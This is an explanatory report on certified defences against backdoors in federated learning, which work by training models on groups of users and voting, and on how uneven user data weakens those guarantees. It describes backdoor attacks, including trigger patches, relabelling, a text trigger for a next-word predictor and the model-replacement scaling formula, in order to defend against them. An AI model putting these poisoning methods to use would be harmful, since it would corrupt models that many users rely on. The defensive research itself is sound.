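# Defending jointly trained models against backdoors by voting across groups of users, when users hold different data

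## Backdoors in jointly trained models, and the idea of voting across groups of users

Collaborative learning means training one machine learning model on data from many separate parties. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced its best-known form, federated learning, for phones and tablets. The messages and photographs on a phone are useful for training, but they are often too private or too large to copy to a data centre. In federated learning, they stay on the phone, and the phone and the data centre exchange only the model.

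Training runs in rounds. A central server sends the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters, to all the users (many papers say "clients") or to a random fraction of them. Each user trains its copy on its own examples, then sends back either the changed model or its update, which is the difference between the changed model and the one it received. The server averages what comes back, weighting each user in proportion to its number of examples, and the result is the starting model for the next round. A few hundred rounds are typical even for small image tasks. McMahan and colleagues named this rule Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a 2026 survey by Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, still treats FedAvg as the traditional way to combine updates, and lists deceitful updates and uneven data among its weak points.

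### What a malicious user can do

The server never sees the users' examples, so it cannot check them. An attacker can also pose as users by taking over real devices or simulating many fake phones on one powerful computer, as Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FLCert*.

Such a user can cheat in two ways. In data poisoning, it alters its own training examples and then follows the protocol. In model poisoning, it alters the update it sends. Model poisoning is more general, because an attacker can always compute the update that tampered data would have produced and send that.

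Attackers also have different goals. Some try to reduce the model's overall accuracy, which tends to expose them. A backdoor is harder to notice because the attacker trains the model to output a chosen target class whenever a chosen trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise.

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The attacker takes 100 images of each digit from 1 to 9, stamps a 3-by-3-pixel patch into the bottom-right corner of each image, relabels all 900 as "0", and trains only on them. A model with this backdoor classifies an ordinary 7 as a 7, but a 7 with the patch as a 0. The trigger can also be a feature already present in the image. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) describes an attack that relabels cars with certain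 stripes as birds. Text models can have backdoors too. One test in FLCert uses the words "pasta from Astoria is" as a trigger, which is meant to make a next-word predictor suggest "delicious".

Ordinary testing does not catch these backdoors. Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the model labels correctly, and no held-out digit has a patch in its corner. Qiao, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning*, describe a backdoored model as one that has learned two tasks: classifying normal inputs correctly, and a side task that applies only to inputs with the trigger. A model can score perfectly on the main task whether or not it has learned the side task. Some defences try to reconstruct a hidden trigger from the finished model or look for unusual activity inside it. Qiao and colleagues note that these work against several classical backdoors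 but fail against some newer ones.

### Why one user is enough

A plain average gives the server no control over the size of users' updates, so one bad user among a hundred can still do harm. If the server had some control over their size, averaging would dilute that user's influence.

Take a single parameter with the value 2.0 and five users of equal weight. Four honest users each send back 2.1. The fifth wants the value to be 3.0. If it sends 3.0, the average comes to 2.28 and the attack mostly fails. If it multiplies its intended change by five and sends 7.0, the average is 3.08, which is what it wanted plus a small honest contribution. The general recipe, which Nakada and colleagues use under the name model replacement, is

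w_sent = w + (n/k) × (w_bad − w)

where w is the current model, w_bad is the backdoored model that the attacker has trained, n is the number of users in the average and k is the number of attackers who cooperate. In their experiments with 100 users and one shared model, between one and three attackers were enough for the trigger to work almost every time. Plain sabotage is just as easy: in FLCert, Cao and colleagues assume that one malicious user can cancel out everybody else's updates, so that the model learns nothing.

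Some defences replace the plain average with a rule that extreme updates can't distort as easily. Krum keeps only the update closest to the others, while trimmed mean discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. These rules limit crude attacks like the one above, but they work by spotting outliers, and an attacker who knows this can shape its update to resemble the honest ones. Qiao and colleagues add that even when such a rule guarantees that training settles on a good model, it doesn't prevent a backdoor, because the model can still learn the side task as well.

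### Voting, as first proposed for poisoned examples

Subset aggregation trains several models, each on part of the data, and combines their outputs, usually by a vote. It does not distinguish good contributions from bad, but an attacker whose data reaches only a few of the models controls only those models' votes.

The idea comes from centralised training, where one organisation holds all the data and some of the examples may be poisoned. Two papers from the summer of 2020 established its two basic versions.

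Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into disjoint subsets using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values. Each example's subset depends only on that example, so an attacker who inserts a new image cannot move any other image to a different subset. They train one model on each subset and choose the class with the most votes. Inserting or deleting one example therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so it can change two votes. On MNIST, they proved that more than 500 insertions or deletions would leave the answer unchanged for at least half of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs, the figure was nine.

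Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, started from bootstrap aggregating, or bagging, an ensemble method from 1996. Each model trains on its own random sample of the whole training set, so an example may appear in several samples or in none. In their illustration, one of three models draws the only poisoned example, and the two clean models outvote it. In the experiment, they trained 1,000 models on 100 examples each. With 100 poisoned examples in the MNIST training set, they could still guarantee a correct answer on 91.1% of test images. Three earlier methods with provable guarantees could guarantee 0% against the same attack, even on an easier version of the task with only two digits.

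Levine and Feizi mention a 2011 proposal to use bagging against poisoning, but it came without a proof. Work in 2020 added the certificate, a guarantee that no poisoning below a stated size can change the answer for one particular test input. The certificate is exact for disjoint subsets but holds only with high probability for random ones, because there are too many possible subsets to train a model on each and the defender has to estimate the vote from a sample. Levine and Feizi reported larger certificates for the median test image than Jia and colleagues did, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

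Later work refined both versions. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the disjoint scheme by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed plan. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022), Chen, Li and colleagues replace bagging's random draws with deterministic, hash-based selection, which limits how many models any one poisoned example can affect.

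A proof about training data can also cover triggers added later, when somebody uses the model, because a 7 with a patch is just another test input. If enough models trained without poisoned data classify it as a 7, the vote comes out as 7. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this holds only if the trigger does not work on a model trained without poisoned data. Small triggers seem to meet this condition. In FLCert, Cao and colleagues found that their guarantees covered about as many inputs with the trigger as without it.

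### From poisoned examples to poisoned users

A certificate expressed as a number of poisoned examples is of little use in federated learning, because a single malicious user can poison as many of its own examples as it likes. In Nakada and colleagues' experiment, the one attacker among a hundred users trains on 900 poisoned images, more than the roughly 500 insertions that Levine and Feizi could certify for half of the MNIST test images. Hashing individual examples would also scatter those 900 images across the subsets, so one user could influence most or all of the models.

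So the defender has to count users, with either all of a user's data going into a model or none of it. In 2021, Cao and colleagues made this change for the random version. The server draws random groups of users and runs ordinary federated learning separately within each group. Qiao and colleagues, also in 2021, recast both of the 2020 schemes in terms of users. FLCert then offered both versions. In its disjoint version, the server assigns users to groups by hashing their IDs, which they cannot change after registration, so a malicious user cannot choose its group.

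Any such scheme has n users, M models, r users training each model, and k attackers working together. If the groups are disjoint, k attackers can corrupt at most k of the M models, but if the groups are random, one attacker may belong to several groups. Either way, each model learns from r users instead of n. This reduces accuracy somewhat but does little other harm if every user holds a representative sample of the full data, which real users rarely do.

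### Measuring how much users' data differ

If all the training examples are shuffled and dealt out to users at random, each user holds a small but representative sample, and the data are IID (independent and identically distributed) across users. When the data don't meet this condition, they are called non-IID. McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as normal in federated learning, since the data on a phone reflect its owner's habits.

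Researchers study the effect under controlled conditions by dividing a standard dataset unevenly. The experiments on voting defences do this in three ways.

Qiao and colleagues draw each user's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of splitting a whole into random shares. A smaller value of its parameter, alpha, makes the mixes more uneven. They test alpha values of 10, 1 and 0.1.

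FLCert uses a "degree of non-IID", written q below, which works in the opposite direction, so a larger q means more uneven data. With ten classes, q = 0.1 means an even spread. Cao and colleagues use q = 0.5 as their non-IID setting.

Nakada and colleagues study the extreme case, class-disjoint data. Their 100 users fall into five types of 20. Each type holds two of the ten classes, and no two types share a class.

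| Setting (ten classes) | What one user holds |
|---|---|
| alpha = 10 | Many classes, in unequal amounts |
| alpha = 1 | A clearly lopsided mix |
| alpha = 0.1 | Almost everything from one class or very few |
| q = 0.1 | Roughly equal amounts of every class |
| q = 0.5 | A skewed mix |
| q = 0.9 | A very uneven mix |
| Class-disjoint | Two classes in equal amounts, for instance only 0s and 1s, and nothing else |

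These scales cannot be converted into one another. A result at alpha = 0.1 and a result at q = 0.5 come from different kinds of unevenness, and usually from different numbers of users, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

### Two ways to score a defence

Certified accuracy for a given number k of malicious users is the share of test inputs that a defence classifies correctly, with a proof that those users could not change the answer. In 2021, Cao and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 88% on MNIST with 20 malicious users out of 1,000, using 500 models with ten users each and an even division of the data. The guarantee is subject to a small statistical error because the groups are random.

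The defender can compute certified accuracy without staging an attack. They train the models with honest users only, count the votes on each test input, and work out the most votes that k attackers could flip. FLCert and CARVY-FL both report that one malicious user brings the certified accuracy of a single shared model down to about zero, because there is only one vote to flip. Zero certified accuracy means that no correct prediction can be guaranteed under attack, though the model may still classify some inputs correctly.

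Researchers measure attack success rate by running an actual attack. They plant a backdoor during training, put the trigger on test inputs that do not belong to the target class, and count how often the final answer is the target class, so a lower rate is better. The result depends on the details of the attack, including the choice of trigger, the scaling of the updates and the groups the attackers happened to be in. A low rate shows only that this attack failed, and a cleverer one may still succeed. Jia and colleagues complain that defences supported only by this kind of evidence often break once attackers adapt.

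Certified accuracy, by contrast, is often lower than the accuracy under a real attack. The calculation assumes that every model whose group includes even one attacker votes exactly as the attacker wants, which real attacks do not always achieve. Nakada and colleagues compute the guarantee on a fixed test set, and it carries over to new inputs only if they come from the same distribution. When groups are random, sampling error can also make a certificate wrong. In FLCert, Cao and colleagues set this error so that about one run in 1,000 would issue a wrong certificate for at least one test input.

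## Disjoint or random groups with a majority vote

Hashing user IDs and drawing groups at random both ignore what data the users hold, but there is still a strong case for these two simple schemes.

The guarantee holds for any attack, even if malicious users coordinate and change tactics every round, because Cao and colleagues assume that every model attackers can reach is compromised.

They contrast this with CRFL, a 2021 method that certifies a single shared model. CRFL covers one particular backdoor attack, in which all the attackers train on backdoored data and scale up their updates in the same round. It also requires a limit on how much the attackers change their data, and a real attacker can ignore both conditions. The theory behind robust averaging rules such as Krum and trimmed mean only bounds how far attackers can move the model's parameters. It does not guarantee that the predicted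 label for any particular input stays the same.

The guarantee also holds for any training algorithm, such as FedAvg, Krum or trimmed mean, and different groups can use different ones. The choice does affect how often the models vote correctly. Of the five algorithms that Cao and colleagues tried, Krum did worst because it keeps only one user's update, which makes its models less accurate. FLTrust, which gives the server a small clean dataset to check updates against, did best when there were few attackers.

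Finally, the server can form the groups using only a list of user IDs or a random number generator. It does not have to learn what kind of data anyone holds, which suits a system meant to keep those data private. It also does not have to decide who looks suspicious, so it does not exclude honest users merely because their data are unusual.

### Disjoint groups

The disjoint version is FLCert-D, where D stands for "deterministic". A hash function turns each user ID into a number from 1 to M, and users with the same number form a group. In the experiments, the IDs were random 64-bit numbers and the hash function was Python's built-in one.

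The proof compares the vote with and without attackers, and it works only if every group with no attackers in it votes the same way both times. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this because it uses random numbers, for instance to set the model's starting parameters and to choose the examples for each step. Training twice on the same users' data can therefore produce models that disagree on some inputs. Cao and colleagues fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" numbers, so that the same group of honest users always produces the same model.

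Now take one test input. Suppose that with only honest users, class y gets the most votes and class z comes second, with v_y and v_z votes. Then k users turn malicious. Each belongs to one group, so at most k models change. The most damaging change is for a model to switch from y to z, which takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up. After the attack,

votes for y ≥ v_y − k

votes for z ≤ v_z + k

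The vote margin has shrunk by at most 2k, so y still wins outright if v_y − v_z is greater than 2k.

If the margin is exactly 2k, the attackers can force a tie. Breaking ties at random would bring chance back into a guarantee that is meant to have none, so FLCert-D picks the tied class with the smallest index. Class y therefore survives a tie with z if it comes earlier in the list of classes. The full condition is

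k ≤ (v_y − v_z − t) / 2

where t is 1 if z comes before y in the list and 0 otherwise. The largest whole number k that meets this condition is the certified security level of that input.

Suppose 20 models classify a handwritten digit. Twelve vote for "3", four for "5", two for "8" and two for "9", so the margin is eight. Four attackers could bring the vote to 8–8, but "3" would still win because ties go to the smaller digit, so the certificate covers four attackers. If the four votes for "5" had gone to "1" instead, "1" would win the tie and the certificate would cover only three.

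Nakada and colleagues write the same rule slightly differently. They subtract the tie correction from the margin and then require the result to be at least 2k. For certified accuracy, they measure the margin for the true class.

The number of groups limits how many attackers the vote can withstand. Even if all M models agree, the certificate covers only about M/2 attackers, so 500 models can withstand at most 249 or 250, depending on how ties are broken. More groups raise this limit but leave fewer users in each, which makes the individual models less accurate. Cao and colleagues found that a larger M let the vote tolerate more attackers but lowered its accuracy when there were none.

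Hashing does not make the groups equal in size either. With 1,000 users and 500 groups, the average is two users per group. If the hash scatters IDs as random numbers would, a calculation for this report gives roughly 70 groups with no users and another 70 with four or more.

The same argument works outside classification. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to systems that learn by trial and error which action to take in each situation. They group participants by hashing their IDs, train one decision-making model per group and let the models vote on the next action.

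If the action is a quantity, such as how hard to push a cart, a vote makes little sense because the models rarely output exactly the same number. Fang and colleagues instead take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the outputs. Their guarantee is weaker in this case, because attackers who number fewer than half the groups can still shift the chosen action, though only by a bounded distance.

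### Random groups

In the random version, the server forms each of the M groups independently by drawing r different users from the full list of n users. This scheme's later name is FLCert-P, with P for "probabilistic". A user belongs to rM/n groups on average, which is five with the 2021 defaults of 1,000 users, 500 models and ten users per model, but some users will be in more and some in fewer.

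The number of models a given attacker reaches therefore depends on chance. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing a much larger vote, with one model for every possible group of r users. Every user then belongs to the same number of groups, and it makes no difference which k users are malicious.

Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r users from n. A group is free of attackers if all its members come from the n − k honest users, and there are C(n − k, r) such groups. The share of groups free of attackers is therefore

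C(n − k, r) / C(n, r)

The remaining groups contain at least one attacker. Let p_y and p_z be the shares of the vote for the leading class and the runner-up when everybody is honest. In the worst case, every group with an attacker in it used to vote for y and now votes for z, so the gap between the two shrinks by twice the share of affected groups. The answer stands if

p_y − p_z > 2 − 2 × C(n − k, r) / C(n, r)

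With 1,000 users and groups of ten, one attacker affects 1% of the possible groups, so any gap above 0.02 is enough. Twenty attackers affect about 18% of them and require a gap of about 0.37. Sixty-six attackers affect just under half, and 67 affect more than half, so even a unanimous vote is no longer safe.

Disjoint groups of ten would give 100 models and a limit of 49 or 50 attackers. The random scheme has a higher limit because some groups contain two or three attackers, and a second attacker in a group does no extra damage. In the worst case for disjoint groups, every attacker is in a different group, so each one corrupts an additional model.

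The group size r has much the same effect here as M does in the disjoint version. In the 2021 experiments, larger groups gave higher accuracy when all users were honest, but their certified accuracy fell to zero with fewer attackers.

### Why the limit is tight

Cao and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve on this limit without assuming something about the training algorithm. For the case of one more attacker than the formula allows, they construct an artificial training algorithm that is consistent with the known bounds on the vote shares but responds as badly as possible to attack. When the formula's limit is above zero, every group containing an attacker votes for z under this algorithm, but would have voted for y if all its members had been honest. The gap between y and z therefore shrinks as much as possible, and y loses or ties.

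Real training algorithms probably never behave quite like this, but a guarantee for every algorithm has to cover this one. A defender could certify more attackers from the same vote only by using some knowledge of how training works, which Cao and colleagues leave to future work.

They state the theorem only for random groups. The argument for disjoint groups is short. If there is one more attacker than the formula allows, and each attacker is in a different group that voted for y, they can switch enough votes to overturn the result.

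The proof shows that no better guarantee follows from a given honest vote, but it does not show that the honest vote is as good as it could be. If a different way of forming groups makes the honest models agree on the right class more often, the margins grow, and the same formula gives larger certificates. Nakada and colleagues rely on this when they keep FLCert's vote and proof and change only which users go into which group.

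### What it costs to sample the groups

A vote over all possible groups is usually infeasible, as it was for bagging. With groups of ten, there are 1.73 × 10^13 possible groups for 100 users and about 2.6 × 10^23 for 1,000 users. So the server estimates the full vote from a sample, its M models.

If a share p_y of all possible models would vote for y, each sampled model votes for y with probability p_y. The number of votes for y among M models then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson method (1934) uses the observed count to compute a lower bound on p_y. The bound is the value of p_y at which a count at least this high would have a small probability, chosen in advance.

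Cao and colleagues use one minus the lower bound on p_y for the runner-up's share, instead of estimating that share separately. This allows for the possibility that every other vote goes to a single label.

The same 500 models classify all 10,000 MNIST test images, so the allowed error of one run in 1,000 has to cover the whole test set. Each image's share is 0.001/10,000, or one in ten million.

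This strictness limits how many attackers a certificate can cover, even when all 500 models agree on an image. The probability of such agreement is p_y^500, and setting it equal to one in ten million gives a lower bound on p_y of about 0.9683. The runner-up's probability could then be as high as 0.0317, which leaves a gap of about 0.9366. That is enough to certify against 60 attackers, which requires a gap above 0.926, but not 61, which requires a gap above 0.9373.

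Therefore, no image can be certified against more than 60 attackers, however good the models are. This matches the published experiment, in which certified accuracy reached zero at 61 attackers. The same calculation gives these ceilings for other numbers of models.

| Models trained (1,000 users, ten per model) | Lower bound on p_y after a unanimous vote | Most attackers a certificate can cover (calculated) |
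|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.447 | None: no certificate possible |
| 24 | 0.511 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.851 | 42 |
| 500 | 0.968 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.984 | 63 |
| All possible groups | 1 (exact) | 66 |

Cao and colleagues measured the same pattern. Certified accuracy rose a lot when they increased the number of models from 100 to 500, but only marginally from 500 to 1,000.

The top rows of the table explain an odd result in FLCert. On CIFAR-10, with 100 users and 20 models, the random version could not certify a single image against even one attacker, while the disjoint version could. Cao and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate estimates from so few models. The algorithm abstains unless the lower bound on p_y is above one half. Even if all 20 models agree, the bound is only 0.447, so the algorithm has to abstain on every image. With this error budget, it takes 24 unanimous models to raise the bound above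 one half, and 27 to certify an image against one attacker when each model has five of the 100 users.

The same thing happened with 15 models on HAR, a set of smartphone sensor readings from 30 people, used to classify activities such as walking and standing. Raising the number of models to 500, each trained on two people's data, made certificates possible again, for up to eight attackers, but required much more computation.

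Thirty people form only 435 pairs, so sampling isn't necessary. In 2021, Cao and colleagues trained a model on every pair, which made the guarantee exact. Certified accuracy reached zero at nine attackers, as the formula predicts, because 225 of the 435 pairs, more than half, include at least one of the nine.

Sampling has another disadvantage that matters more when the models disagree. The random version requires an absolute majority because it counts all the other votes as if they belonged to one rival, while the disjoint version requires only a lead. With 500 models and the usual error budget, the leading class needs about 62% of the votes before the random version issues any certificate.

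Suppose 225 of 500 models vote for the right class, and no other class gets more than 50 votes. The disjoint version certifies this answer against 87 attackers, while the random version abstains.

The certificate for random groups also applies to the vote over all possible groups, but the server answers queries with only M sampled models. If an attack leaves the full vote nearly tied, the sampled models could choose a different label. Disjoint groups avoid this problem because their certificate applies to the same models that answer the query.

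However, the random version can withstand more attackers. In FLCert's comparison with 1,000 users, 500 models and an average of two users per model, the calculated ceiling is 249 or 250 attackers for disjoint groups and 270 for random ones. This is consistent with measurements on MNIST and on a next-word prediction task built from Reddit posts, where the disjoint version did better with few attackers and the random version did better with many.

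Group size matters more than whether the groups are disjoint or random. The 2021 system trained each model on ten users' data and could certify nothing beyond 60 attackers. FLCert-D used about two users per model and reached 81% certified accuracy on evenly divided MNIST data with 100 attackers. Because the group sizes differed, this gap doesn't show that disjoint groups work better.

Nakada and colleagues chose to improve on disjoint groups because random groups give weak certificates when there are few attackers, and because training many models takes a lot of resources.

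### One user per model

If smaller groups tolerate more attackers, groups of one should tolerate the most. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) describes such a system for organisations that want to train a model together without showing each other their data.

Their setting is secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several servers compute on data none of them can read. Each data owner splits every number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives different shares to different servers. Together, the servers can add, multiply and compare the hidden numbers, but a server cannot recover them from its own shares. Usually, the servers train one model on everyone's hidden data.

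This keeps the data private but makes poisoning harder to spot, because the servers train on whatever they receive without being able to see it. Chaudhari and colleagues tested a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, trained on data from 20 owners. Poisoned data from one owner was enough to make the backdoor work on every target image.

SafeNet moves the training out of the secure computation:

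1. Each owner sets aside some of its data for validation (10% in the experiments) and trains a model on the rest, on its own machines.
2. It splits the finished model and the validation data into shares and sends them to the servers.
3. The servers pool the validation data, measure every model's accuracy on the pool, and drop any model that does not exceed a chosen threshold.
4. For a new input, the remaining models vote inside the secure computation, and the most common class is the answer.

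With n owners there are n models, and each attacker controls one vote. The certificate covers any number of attackers k that is strictly less than half the vote margin. The formula for random groups gives the same condition when the group size r is 1. The share of groups free of attackers is then (n − k)/n, so the gap in vote shares must exceed 2k/n, a lead of more than 2k votes. Chaudhari and colleagues point out this match and note that Cao and colleagues did not consider groups of one. Because there are only n such groups, SafeNet trains a model for each and has no sampling error to allow for.

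A well-made backdoored model does well on ordinary inputs and passes the filter in step 3, so protection against backdoors comes from the vote. In the SafeNet experiments, the poisoned owners mixed 100 backdoored examples into their clean data because a model trained only on poisoned examples would have been easy to filter out.

The filter does remove crudely sabotaged models, but it also removes models from owners whose data do not represent the task well, and those owners may be honest. If an honest owner holds only two of ten classes, its model will probably score badly on the pooled validation data, and the honest side loses a vote when that model is dropped.

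Attackers also contribute validation data, so they could mislabel it to push honest models below the accuracy threshold. Chaudhari and colleagues calculate how much validation data is needed to prevent this with high probability. In their example, with ten owners, two of them poisoned, and a threshold of 30% accuracy, about ten validation examples from each owner are enough, provided that honest models are wrong less than 37.5% of the time. With further assumptions about the honest models' errors, they also derive a limit on how many poisoned owners the whole system can tolerate.

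Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with the 2021 random scheme on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters that they divided among 100 owners by writer. Both systems had 100 models, and the random scheme used groups of two and of four. SafeNet kept a higher certified accuracy when many owners were poisoned.

Part of that advantage must come from sampling. If the random scheme had the same error budget as in the original MNIST experiments, a unanimous vote of 100 sampled models could certify at most 19 attackers with groups of two and 10 with groups of four, by the same calculation as before, compared with SafeNet's limit of 49. Limiting both systems to 100 models is reasonable if the aim is to match the computation needed to answer a query, but the random scheme would have done better with more models.

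Groups of one also take the other side of the trade-off to its extreme, because each model learns from only 1/n of the data. On EMNIST, a single owner's model classified about 54% of test images correctly, while the vote of all the models classified about 79% correctly.

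## How differences between users' data weaken the vote

The guarantees for disjoint and random groups assume nothing about users' data, so they still hold when the data are uneven. Uneven data do change the honest vote, which is the vote the models would cast if there were no attackers.

Suppose 20 disjoint groups vote on an image of a 9. If all 20 models vote for "9", the certificate covers nine attackers. If six of the models were trained without any 9s and vote for "4", the 14 to 6 vote still gives the right answer, but the certificate covers only three attackers. If 11 models vote for "4", the answer is wrong, but the proof still applies and guarantees that one attacker cannot change it.

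Uneven data can therefore reduce protection, accuracy or both. An ordinary accuracy test would show the wrong answer but not the drop in protection from nine attackers to three, while certified accuracy reflects both.

### Less data for each model

Some of the loss occurs even when users' data are alike. To survive k attackers, disjoint groups need a vote margin of more than 2k, so there must be at least 2k + 1 groups even if every model is right. If the groups are equal in size, each model learns from at most this share of the users:

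r/n = 1/(2k + 1)

That is a third of the users for one attacker, a fifth for two and about 5% for ten.

Qiao and colleagues give this as the limit for majority voting in general, but it holds only for disjoint groups, and overlapping groups can exceed it. If every user belongs to the same number of groups, one user influences a share r/n of the models, which is also the share of users that each model learns from. A single attacker must influence half the models to force a tie, so r/n can be anything below one half.

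For example, 12 users can form three disjoint groups of four, so each model learns from 33% of the users. If the same users are arranged in a circle, they can instead form 12 overlapping groups of five neighbours, and each model learns from 42% of the users. Each user then belongs to five groups, so one attacker reaches five models and the other seven can outvote them.

For more attackers, the limit follows from the formula for random groups that Cao and colleagues derived. If all the honest models agree, the gap between the top two classes is 1, and the condition becomes

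C(n − k, r) / C(n, r) > 1/2

For the vote to withstand k attackers, more than half of the possible groups must contain none of them. With 12 users in groups of four, 67% of the groups are free of attackers if there is one attacker, but only 42% are if there are two. Groups of three can withstand two attackers, because 55% of the groups contain neither. With groups of six, exactly half include a single attacker, who can therefore force a tie.

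No other arrangement of equal-sized groups can do better in a plain majority vote. If k attackers are chosen at random from n users, a group of r users contains none of them with probability C(n − k, r) / C(n, r), so on average this share of groups is free of attackers. Some choice of attackers must therefore leave at most this share of groups free of them.

When there are many users, the limit on r/n is close to 1 − 2^(−1/k). The table compares it with the limit for disjoint groups.

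| Attackers (k) | Largest share of users per model, disjoint groups (calculated) | Limit for evenly overlapping groups, many users (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 29% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Letting groups overlap helps, but for large k it lets each model train on only about 40% more data. Each model's share of the data still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, and the server usually has to train many more models.

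These limits also assume that every model without an attacker votes correctly. If a tenth of those models give the same wrong answer, the vote needs about 13 disjoint groups instead of 11 to withstand five attackers. With more groups, each model learns from fewer users, which tends to make more of the models wrong.

Small groups can work surprisingly well when data is spread evenly across users. In the FLCert experiment that reached 81% certified accuracy with 100 attackers, each of the 1,000 users held about 60 MNIST images, so a typical group of two had about 120 images, roughly a dozen of each digit. If each user held images of only two digits, the group would still have about 120 images, but they would cover at most four digits, and the group's model would have no examples of at least six.

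### Classes that a group never sees

In Nakada and colleagues' class-disjoint setting, each of the five types of user holds data from two of the ten classes. A group's model is therefore trained on all ten classes only if the group includes every type.

If users are drawn at random from a large population, the probability that a group of five contains all five types is 5!/5^5, or about 4%. It rises to about 52% for a group of ten and 94% for a group of 20. On average, a group of five contains between three and four types, so its model trains on about seven of the ten classes.

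The required group size grows quickly as each user holds fewer classes. If each user held only one of the ten classes, a random group would need about 50 users to have a 95% chance of covering all ten.

A model trained without examples of a class will almost never output that class, because training only lowers that class's score. More data from the same users does not help, since another thousand images of 0s and 1s contain no information about 7s.

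Missing classes can also mean that no model learns to tell two classes apart, even though each class appears in some group's data. Nakada and colleagues describe two groups, one with only 0s and 1s and the other with only 2s and 3s. Given a 2 that looks somewhat like a 1, the first group's model votes for "1" and the second group's model votes for "2". The vote is tied, even though both models may be very accurate on their own digits.

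This requirement is stricter than having examples of the right class. With 100 users, 20 of each type, about 68% of random groups of five include someone who holds 2s, but only about 43% of all groups include holders of both 1s and 2s. Only the models trained on those groups' data can learn to tell 1s from 2s using examples of both.

Even a group that covers every class may produce a weaker model than a group with the same amount of evenly distributed data. In ordinary federated learning, each user's local training pulls the shared model towards that user's own classes, and the average of these pulls can be a poor direction for the whole task. This effect, called client drift, slows training and lowers accuracy. Nakada and colleagues train all their group models with SCAFFOLD, a method in which the server and users track this bias and correct for it. However, SCAFFOLD cannot make up for missing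 data when nobody in the group holds a class.

### Smaller vote margins

The effect on protection is easiest to see with a fixed number of users. Take 100 users, 20 of each type, and split them at random into groups of equal size. Assume that a model votes correctly if its group includes the right type, and that all the other models agree on one wrong class. The expected margin is then

M × (1 − 2 × share of groups that lack the type)

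With 20 groups of five, about 32% of the groups lack a given type. On average, 13.6 models vote for the right class and 6.4 for the wrong one, so the margin is 7.2 instead of 20. The table gives the same calculation for other group sizes, counting a tie as a loss.

| Groups (M) | Users per group (r) | Groups with all five types | Groups lacking a given type | Expected margin | Attackers covered, uneven data | Attackers covered, even data |
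|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 97% | 0.7% | 4.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 57% | 9.5% | 8.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 32% | 7.2 | 3 | 9 |
| 25 | 4 | None | 40% | 4.8 | 2 | 12 |
| 50 | 2 | None | 64% | Below zero | None: the answer is wrong | 24 |

All the figures are calculated, and the "even data" column assumes that every model is right. The result for ten groups is borderline. If the users came from a very large population instead of an exact split of 100, the margin would be 7.9 and the certificate would cover three attackers.

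When data is spread evenly across users, doubling the number of groups roughly doubles the protection, as long as the models stay accurate. When it is spread unevenly, going from five groups to ten still helps, but the benefit disappears with more groups. At 50 groups, most models had no training examples of a given class, and they outvote the models that did.

The assumption that all the wrong votes agree is pessimistic. If the 6.4 wrong votes in the 20-group case were spread so that no wrong class got more than two, the margin would be about 11.6 and the certificate would cover five attackers. How much the wrong votes spread depends on the task. For example, models trained on 9s but no 4s will probably often label a 4 as a 9, so their wrong votes will agree.

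The other assumption, that a model votes correctly whenever its group includes the right type, is optimistic. Nakada and colleagues use similar reasoning to design their groups, but they call it an intuitive hypothesis rather than a guarantee, because a correct vote also depends on how well the model trains and how similar the classes look.

The margin for a given type can also fall below its average by chance. In the 20-group case, the number of groups that lack the type has a standard deviation of about 1.3, and each additional group without it reduces the margin by two. If nine groups lack it, the count is 11 to 9 and one attacker can force a tie. Since there are five types, one of them will often do noticeably worse than average. Nakada and colleagues report that certified accuracy in this setting is highly sensitive to which users are grouped together.

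Assigning users to groups by hashing their IDs makes the average margin slightly worse, because the groups also differ in size. Each of the 20 users of a given type then has a 19-in-20 chance of not being in a particular group, so about 36% of the groups have no users of that type. The expected margin falls to 5.7, which is enough to withstand two attackers.

### Unused users and rare classes

Disjoint groups at least use everybody. Random groups can leave some users out.

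In FLCert, Cao and colleagues set the size of the random groups to n/M, so that a user does the same amount of work on average as with disjoint groups. With 1,000 users and 500 models, each group has two users. There are 1,000 places for 1,000 users, but some users get several places and others get none. A given user misses all 500 groups with probability

(1 − 2/1,000)^500 ≈ 0.37

So about 370 users contribute nothing. By the same calculation, about 36 of 100 users would go unused in FLCert's CIFAR-10 setting, and about 11 of 30 in its smartphone-sensor setting. Larger groups would leave out far fewer users, only about seven of 1,000 with 500 groups of ten.

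Cao and colleagues note that some users may not take part and that the guarantee still holds if they don't. When data are spread evenly, leaving these users out does only modest harm because their data resemble everyone else's. When data are uneven, they could be the only users who hold a class. The chance that no model trains on that class is 37% if only one user holds it and about 5% if three do.

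However, including these users helps little, because on average each of them reaches only one model out of 500. Even if that model learns the class perfectly, the other 499 will outvote it. The same is true of disjoint groups.

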